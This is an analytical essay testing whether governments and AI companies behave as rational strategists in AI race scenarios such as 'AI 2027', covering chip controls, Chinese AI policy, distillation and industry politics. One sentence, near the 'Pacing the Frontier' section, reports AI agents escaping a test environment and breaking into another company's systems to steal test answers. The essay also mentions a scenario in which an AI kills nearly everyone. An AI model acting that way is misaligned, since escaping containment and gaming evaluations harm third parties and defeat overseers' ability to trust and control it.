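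The timing counts against a purely strategic explanation. The government published the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. That was a poor day to choose if the plan was to avoid a quarrel. Four days earlier, Huang had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. A small group of officials was already working on the rule in August, before the scandal, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Strategy can therefore explain much of what the rule does, but the date probably came from the scandal and from Bessent winning the argument. A forecaster could have predicted the rule from American interests without getting close to the month it was published.

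### What the controls amounted to

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish the administration's chip export licences (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The release embarrassed a president of his own party. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD could receive 272,000 of the approved chips, almost a third. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says are backed by the Chinese military.

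These approvals are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A sale also needs a willing buyer, and Beijing may not want to rely on Nvidia. Chips that haven't been delivered can't make China dependent on American technology, so by July the strategy had achieved little, even if it was sound.

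Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The same department had approved the direct sale of more than a thousand times that many chips. It is hard to reconcile both numbers with a single level of concern about Chinese computing power, although the rule requires a licence rather than banning access, and the government may prefer sales it can tax to remote access it can't monitor.

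Even the winning side described the policy inaccurately. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, but eleven months earlier Trump had approved the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.

Some of the confusion arose because the administration said in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing Biden's worldwide rule but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied. Officials disagreed over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been free to buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, a gap that may have lasted 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A rival trying to infer American aims from this episode would probably mistake administrative delay for strategy.

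### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has acted against Anthropic, a leading American AI developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger military systems (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

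There is a serious strategic argument for the designation. An army can't base its plans on software that may refuse an order, particularly if the manufacturer can change the software's behaviour with an update. And if one company wins the right to set conditions, others may ask for the same, so punishing the first could be easier than negotiating with all of them. The non-strategic explanation is that officials were angry with a company that had criticised them in public, and punished it with the most damaging tool they had.

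Courts have accepted both explanations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. The appeals ruling doesn't settle the officials' motives, since the risk can be real even if they acted out of spite.

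In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with several Anthropic employees working inside the agency. If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic might interfere with its models, it should have stopped using them for sensitive work. Their continued use is easier to explain if the department wanted leverage over the contract, or if the hackers and the Secretary's office had different priorities.

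The aims that scenarios usually give Washington do little to explain these actions. A government that cared only about beating China would have reason to protect a leading laboratory, or at least to let the contract lapse and buy from someone else. Deterring other suppliers could justify the harsher step, but only if the government valued unrestricted use of AI more than what it would lose by weakening Anthropic. Officials may have made that judgement, but the California ruling is evidence that they also had another motive.

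The dispute is also a partial test of the claim in *AI 2027* that the courts are too slow and too deferential to matter. Two courts ruled within a few months of each other, which is fast for the law. But in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the designation was still in force. That would be too late in a scenario where AI makes a year's progress every week. Congress could settle the underlying question by law, and Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans.

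### Who may test the most advanced models

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets companies voluntarily submit the most capable models for government testing. It also gives the government early access to models that are good at hacking.

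A rational actor could have made both decisions. In early 2025 the dangers looked more speculative, and reporting rules seemed burdensome with no obvious benefit. By mid-2026 models could find and exploit weaknesses in real software, so a government that wanted to defend its own networks or attack others had good reason to see the models first. The aim could have been American advantage both times, even though the facts had changed. The NSA's use of Mythos fits this account well.

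How the order came about fits the assumption of rational action less well. According to Transformer, Trump pulled the order at the last minute, and Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, revived it with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Trump signed it the following week. David Sacks, who had led the effort to stop it, then tried to present it as a win. The evidence about AI probably didn't change twice in a week, but different advisers could have reached the President in that time. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" and said it surprised him.

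Bargaining explains the events of that week, but it may not explain the policies that emerged over the year. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that an order of this kind was inevitable because opposition to all regulation was bound to fail. If he is right, Sacks could delay the order but not prevent it, and a forecast that ignored Sacks would have been wrong only by weeks. Nobody can test what would have happened in 2026 without Wiles. But officials first blocked both the testing order and the chip rule, and both still ended up where a worried but competitive government would have wanted them, which suggests he may be right.

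The order left the government poorly informed about AI companies' internal use of their own models. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it, and asked how much officials would now learn about such use. *AI 2027* raises the same worry about Britain's agreement with OpenBrain.

### The bill that both parties had reason to stop

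Congress has moved more slowly than the White House. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office lists the main provisions. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to report dangerous incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at stake. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Licensed outside auditors would check whether the plans were adequate. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

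Transformer called the bill the best AI safety bill yet but doubted it would pass. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the November midterms, and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical for its own reasons. Everyone in this account could be acting rationally. A Democrat who expected to win the House could reasonably hope to write a stronger bill in January. If everyone reasons this way, Congress passes nothing for seven months, even if a majority would prefer the bill to no law.

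The opposition followed the election calendar and not any finding about AI. This timing is evidence against the usual strategic explanation, in which the nation weighs the benefits and drawbacks of regulation and decides to wait. That explanation would account for the same inaction, but it leads to a different forecast. The midterms should make little difference if the nation had chosen to wait, whereas a law becomes more likely after them if the parties were only waiting for the vote.

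The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside a few local contests. The government's AI policy may therefore change because of an election that was mostly about other things, and reasoning about AI strategy would not predict that kind of volatility.

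Even after a law passes, a working regulator would take time to build. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about a separate OpenAI proposal to require models to go through the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The Center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as the Center had the staff and tools to keep up. Khan also warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while methods for measuring the risks may take years to develop. Under the Great American AI Act, if licensing the auditors took two years, companies would similarly spend two of the three years with no state rules on development and no working federal audits.

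### The direction beneath the reversals

Support for building data centres changed little between Biden and Trump. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres. Trump revoked that order in July but replaced it with one that speeds up data centre permits. The government also barred direct sales of the most advanced American chips to China under both presidents, and Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Neither president required companies to get a licence before releasing a model. In the reported disputes over chips, Anthropic and testing, officials argued about how to win the competition with China and on what terms, and none seems to have proposed slowing American AI down.

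In January 2025, a forecaster could have ignored the factions in Washington and predicted only that the government would help American companies build AI, restrict China's access to the best chips and avoid binding limits on American models. All three predictions would have been right by the end of 2026. This supports much of the way AI scenarios portray the United States, but it is weaker evidence for the assumption that governments act rationally. Policy would also keep a steady direction if an agency repeated last year's policy with small changes, or if officials who disagreed on other things happened to agree on one.

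The agreement may not extend far beyond Washington. Transformer cites a survey of 15 large economies in which Americans were the least supportive of building AI data centres, with 26% in favour. New York's legislature has passed a one-year moratorium on them, and the governor of Illinois has suspended their tax breaks. A House committee suspected that China was behind some of the opposition and asked the White House to investigate. This has been the most stable part of American policy, but that could change if the new Congress takes up the voters' complaints.

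The direction of government action also matters less in a scenario where events move quickly. About six months passed between Trump's first approval of action on diverted chips and the November 2026 rule. In *AI 2027*, six months pass between China's theft of Agent-2 and the White House's discovery that AIs are doing most of the research. A government that reliably acts in its interests, but only six months after its president agrees to act, would be too late for most of the events in that scenario.

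## Whether China's leaders behave as the race scenarios assume

In a race scenario, American leaders keep going largely because they expect China to overtake them if they stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one country dominate the rest, that it matters a great deal which country that is, and that a rival is already racing or probably will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a race is under way.

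A story like *AI 2027*, in which China races to build advanced AI, works only if three claims about China's leaders are true. The first is that they believe advanced AI will be decisive and that they are behind. The second is that they want to win more than they want the things they would have to give up to race. The third is that they can concentrate chips, money and people on one project, or steal what they lack.

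These claims are hard to tell apart from the outside. A government might settle for spreading cheap AI through its factories because it believed in superintelligence but had few chips, or because it had plenty of chips but thought superintelligence was hype.

### What Beijing believes about advanced AI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets the Chinese government's priorities up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The main programme, "AI+", aims to expand the use of AI in science, industry, public services and government. The planners say only that China will "explore" ways of developing AGI. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference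 to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the cautious verb may mean that Beijing doubts whether scaling up current models is the only route to AGI.

By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that an emphasis on applications doesn't show indifference to AGI, because frontier research and everyday applications support each other. Its *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the goal of AGI to a 2017 national plan that included research on general AI. The city of Beijing backed a new AGI institute in 2020, Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields for support. That same month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI.

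The local programmes show that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research, but they are weaker evidence of what the top leaders expect from it. Xi's quoted remarks were about AI in general, and Jamestown interpreted them as an endorsement of AGI. The Chinese term for AGI literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something much less dramatic than a machine that outperforms every human expert.

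Jamestown also finds AGI-linked targets in the AI+ guidelines of August 2025. But Gong Ke, a Chinese professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, says the document doesn't mention AGI or chips. He adds that this reflects a greater emphasis on adoption, not a failure to understand their importance. China's leaders had already discussed AGI in April 2023, at a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi, according to Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*.

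Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The race scenarios depend on a stronger belief, that the first country to build superintelligence will have won. No official document cited here shows that China's leaders believe this, though they would have little reason to publish it if they did.

It is much clearer that China's leaders know they are behind, at least in chips. The Five-Year Plan demands "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and authorises "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

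### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is the best recent evidence about its aims, because importing the chip would speed up Chinese AI but make China less self-reliant. Washington allowed sales in December 2025. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000.

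By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On the mainland, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, but their government was holding most of them back.

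A government that cared only about reaching superintelligence first, and expected it soon, would probably have let in foreign chips, but one planning for a longer race might not. Suppose Chinese factories produce 1 unit of computing power this year. With a protected home market, their output grows by 50% a year. If China allows imports, it gains another 1 unit every year, but the factories lose customers and grow by only 30%. After two years, China's annual supply is 2.25 units with protection and 2.69 with imports. Protection leads by 3.38 to 3.20 after three years and by 7.59 to 4.71 after five.

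These growth rates are invented, but they show why Beijing's goals can't be inferred from the policy. The policy fits a leadership that values self-reliance for its own sake, or one that wants to win the race and expects it to last until the 2030s. It fits poorly with a leadership that expects the race to end in 2027.

Officials did make an exception for the most advanced work. They wanted companies to use the H200s to train models and to prefer Chinese chips for running them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the July decision as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. Beijing therefore seems willing to relax its rule for frontier AI without abandoning it.

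### Giving models away

The Chinese government also supports open-source AI. Its 2026 work report said that Chinese models had led the development of the world's open-source ecosystem. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone, including the Pentagon, can copy and modify the model. A state that thought its best models were close to becoming decisive weapons would probably keep them secret, as both sides do in *AI 2027*.

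Still, a country that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models, because its rival already has better ones. Free models also attract users who might otherwise build on American ones. Chorzempa points out in DigiChina that the American government praises open models too, for their "geostrategic value", and that the Chinese plan doesn't stop companies such as Alibaba from closing their models. Open release is therefore evidence about how Beijing sees today's models, and the policy could change quickly. If Beijing ordered companies to stop publishing their best models, that would be a good sign that its leaders had started to think more like those in the scenario.

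### Learning from American models

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of one American model in a single operation. The United States has accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, a slower and more commercial approach that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to thousands of questions. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

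That project is described in a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times. Chinese military researchers have done the same with outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

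On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others of "aggressive, malicious" distillation since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agencies said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through several routes to disguise them. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson instead called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

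For forecasting, it matters whether the Chinese government directed the distillation or companies chose to do it themselves. The American agencies said only that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered it. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation, largely as a way to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models. Private companies would have good commercial reasons to do so under almost any government. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers want to catch up, but much weaker evidence of a national plan to win.

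How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is also disputed. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. All three are anonymous, and each side has an interest in its own answer. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying China could "never get ahead" this way. If he is right, distillation would help DeepCent stay two months behind OpenBrain but wouldn't help it win.

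### Computers abroad and waste at home

Chinese companies also rely on data centres outside China. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This suggests that some providers depended mainly on Chinese customers.

Beijing's own import policy may have added to this dependence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. For Beijing, this reserves the home market for Huawei while still letting Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips elsewhere. But it leaves the chips where Washington can more easily restrict them, and the American rule on rented computing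 power followed within three months. A data centre abroad that served Chinese companies with 100,000 H200s would be about 130 times over that rule's threshold.

In *AI 2027*, Beijing concentrates most of China's new AI chips at a single site. China's actual computing power is much more scattered. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in DigiChina that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. State-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own small installations. By one measure, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing has moved to shared cloud services, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

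The Five-Year Plan is partly an attempt to fix this. It includes a national network that would send work to underused data centres, and tighter central control over where new ones are built. Planners will also "explore" very large computing clusters. These steps would make a Tianwan-style project easier, but they show that China was still far from one in March 2026. Schaefer adds that the state can do little more to speed up the development of advanced chips, which is now an engineering problem.

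### Whether Beijing would wake up

Some forecasters accept most of this but expect it to change. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China would make extraordinary efforts to compete once its leaders grasped what AGI meant, and in *AI 2027* China's leader comes to a similar realisation in mid-2026. On this view, Beijing is cautious because its leaders don't yet believe AGI matters that much. They already have the aims and the ability to mobilise, so one alarming demonstration could set off a national effort within months.

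The Chinese government can react fast. Trivium China found it striking that the Five-Year Plan already included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months earlier. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in DigiChina that China's hierarchical system can quickly align laws, permits and local experiments once the government decides that an industry is strategic. Robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States, although American companies started years earlier.

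However, China's leaders may already understand the stakes and still put self-reliance and Party control first. If they became more convinced of AI's importance, they might even hold to those priorities more firmly. A leader who believes AI will decide the balance of power has more reason to avoid relying on chips that a rival can cut off, and to worry about who controls AI at home, including the private companies that make it. The Jamestown Foundation, which thinks Beijing is pursuing AGI in earnest, expects the government to tie the technology closely to Party rule.

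Social stability is another competing aim. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of society could bring enormous growth but also more unrest. A leadership that took AGI seriously might then slow job automation, or at least control it tightly.

The two views predict different responses to a shock. If disbelief is holding Beijing back, a shock should lead it to release the stockpile in Hong Kong, stop publishing its best models and take chips away from commercial work. If the reason is self-reliance, a shock should lead it to spend more on Huawei and keep most of the Nvidia chips out. The hacking skills that American models had by mid-2026 were already a fairly strong warning, and as far as outsiders can tell, Beijing responded with a limited import quota. This favours the self-reliance explanation, although a much bigger shock might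 still produce a different response.

### Why each capital looks more deliberate from the other

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels, accidents and delays inside their own government, but they see only what a rival government ends up doing, and infer a plan behind it. When a rival's actions contradict each other, officials are more likely to suspect deceit than confusion.

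Chinese officials have many chances to misread American chip policy. The November rule on rented computing power came just before Trump expected to meet Xi, so they could easily see its timing as a calculated insult or a bid for leverage, though it probably had more to do with the quarrels in Washington. China's Commerce Ministry has described American policy on distillation as part of a pursuit of "monopoly over computing power", but a spokesperson would have reason to say this whatever officials privately thought.

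American officials can make the same mistake about distillation. Suppose an analyst in Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is committed to racing and an 80% chance that it would hold back if the United States did. She then learns of a large distillation campaign, which she thinks would be 90% likely if Beijing were racing. If she knows that companies distil for their own reasons, she might consider such a campaign 60% likely even if Beijing were not racing, and her estimate that it is racing should rise only to 27%. But if she assumes that Chinese companies do what the state tells them, she might consider the campaign only 10% likely if Beijing were not racing, and her estimate would rise to 69%.

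In the trust game described earlier, restraint was the better choice only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too. The first analyst puts that likelihood at 73% and recommends restraint, while the second puts it at 31% and recommends racing. They have the same evidence and goals, and differ only in how united they think China is.

Such an error can be self-fulfilling. Negele and colleagues report that Chinese officials talk less about winning a race and more about economic benefits than American officials do. They also cite critics who fear that talk of a race could bring one about. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a mistaken fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could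 lead to an attack.

Jervis described a tendency to see the other side as more coordinated than it is, but sometimes the other side really is coordinated. China's limits on H200 imports seem to be a central decision, since companies that badly want the chips have largely had to accept the limits.

### Whether China is the steadier player

Many forecasters picture China as more patient and consistent than the United States, and players in the game Intelligence Rising mostly portrayed it that way, partly because the rules encouraged it. That picture is fair over a decade. China has pursued self-reliance and the wide use of AI since at least 2017. But the broad direction of US policy has also been fairly steady, and most of its volatility is from month to month.

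At that scale, Beijing looks less orderly. When it told companies in July that they could buy H200s, it was still working out how many. Four months later, hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting in warehouses. The delay helps Chinese chipmakers and hurts ByteDance and Alibaba. Chinese regulation has also swung sharply before. Zhang says the state tends to leave new industries alone until problems become too visible to ignore, then intervenes hard, as it did in its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

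Local interests pull policy away from national goals. The provincial officials who built unneeded data centres were responding rationally to their targets, but they scattered chips that a national project would need. Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics, finds the Five-Year Plan disappointingly timid about replacing coal, even though China leads the world in solar power. He notes that even without elections, it is politically hard to lay off miners and close companies that pay local taxes. Similar concerns may well make leaders hesitate to automate office work.

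Factional conflict among China's top leaders is the hardest factor to judge. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. His expulsion could mean that Xi is firmly in charge or that he distrusts the people he promoted. The next Party congress, which will decide who leads China afterwards, is due in 2027, in the middle of the period that *AI 2027* covers. Six people told reporters about the Oval Office argument over chips, but nobody has given a comparable account of how Beijing decided on its H200 quota, so China's leaders may appear steadier partly because they are better at keeping their disagreements secret.

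Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American ones and compete in other ways. The exceptions include Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. These executives may be closer than the Politburo to racing as the scenarios describe. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state takes over companies' research and most of their chips. The Five-Year Plan instead promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend money on state-funded projects.

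## AI companies as divided and imperfect strategists

*AI 2027* uses one company, OpenBrain, to represent the leading American AI developers. It explains that OpenBrain is fictional to avoid singling out a real company, and it places the competitors 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain's leaders then trade safety against speed much as a single player does in a race model. Their lead lets them choose, because a company six months ahead can spend three months checking its model and still finish first.

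### Several leaders, weeks apart

Gatlen doubted the idea of a single leader partly because companies learn easily from each other. Max Harms goes further in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which researchers give their own views. He thinks it is "very wrong" to place a leader's competitors three or more months behind, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together when he wrote.

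Harms expects "slipstream effects" to keep AI companies close in capability. Researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and some steal secrets. A company also has to release its models to attract staff and investors, so it can't hide its progress for long. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Harms therefore imagines several companies with equally capable AIs in mid-2027, and possibly a Chinese project level with them.

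Events in 2026 support him so far. In early summer the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Both actions happened within about two months. But *AI 2027* predicted that gaps would widen only once AIs did most of the research, so its prediction could still come true.

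When a company has a smaller lead, slowing down hurts its position more and delays AI progress less. If a company with a six-month lead pauses for three months, it is still three months ahead, and the world reaches the next level of AI three months later. If its lead is one month, the same pause puts it two months behind, and the world reaches that level only one month later because a rival gets there first.

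American rivals give each other a reason to hurry, so China also matters less to the decision in this case, as in the later scenario with NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. But a single government could order all the American companies to slow down, which is much easier than negotiating a treaty.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* makes a more hostile version of the objection, complaining that the story erases every competitor except OpenAI and gives only American AI a chance of being aligned, so that making AI safe and helping America win become the same cause. This complaint doesn't fit the race ending well, since the American AI kills nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project has since moved away from a single leader in its recommendations. Its later plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop AI slowly and in the open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

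### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the company through a non-profit, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

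The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 could have happened without anyone acting irrationally. The directors may have put the mission above the company's value, while many employees liked Altman and were also about to sell shares whose price depended on the company surviving. OpenAI was divided, and the directors seem to have badly misjudged how the staff would respond. A forecaster who had read only the company's legal documents would have expected the board to win.

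*AI 2027* takes some account of this. In its scenario, the White House gives up its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive when employees protest. Harms agrees that employees' loyalty to their own companies and executives would be a major obstacle to merging the American projects.

The entertainment company Fable Studio simulated the crisis in *Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi, Maas and colleagues, 2024), with language models playing the leading figures in a virtual San Francisco. Each model's goal was to control OpenAI or be in the best possible position after five days. The models took turns to travel, make calls and form alliances, and another model chose the winners. Altman returned in only 4 of 20 runs, which the researchers took as a sign that his return had been unlikely.

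That conclusion is too strong. With 20 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and it would describe these models under these instructions, not the real people. The adjudicator's verdicts read like satire. It awarded one run to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for writing job offers while everyone else was "playing CEO musical chairs". In longer runs the models began to hallucinate, and one error led to others. They also tracked time poorly, a serious fault in a crisis that lasted five days. The paper itself gives inconsistent dates for the events, November 2024 in one place and September 2023 in another.

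The simulation's characters were prominent individuals, so it also had little room for the joint threat by hundreds of employees, which probably did most to bring Altman back. Because every character was seeking power or position, none could behave like a director who would rather destroy the company than neglect a duty.

Still, if 20% was about right, a forecaster who always wrote down the most likely next step would have predicted a future for OpenAI without Altman, and been wrong about who ran the company for years afterwards.

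### A letter that management signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

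A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The statement had support from management as well as staff. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

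The differences between companies were clearer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count of signatures as a share of each company's employees on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously absent. If xAI stayed out of a voluntary agreement, the other companies would have to decide whether to slow down without it.

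The signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants the companies to design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the world may urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

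The statement was easy to sign because it asked only for preparation. It therefore shows that the idea of a slowdown had become respectable inside the companies, but it is weak evidence that any of them would agree to a specific one. Mowshowitz thinks asking only for preparation was the right choice, and that it produced about the strongest text so many senior people would sign. Kokotajlo became more optimistic after the statement and revised his published guesses about how the world will handle AI.

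Employees can influence a company even when they don't agree on a policy. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so a chief executive can't easily ignore them. But this influence should shrink as AIs do more of the research. By June 2027 in *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute usefully, so a threat to resign would put much less pressure on the company than it put on OpenAI in 2023.

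### Old quarrels and new data centres

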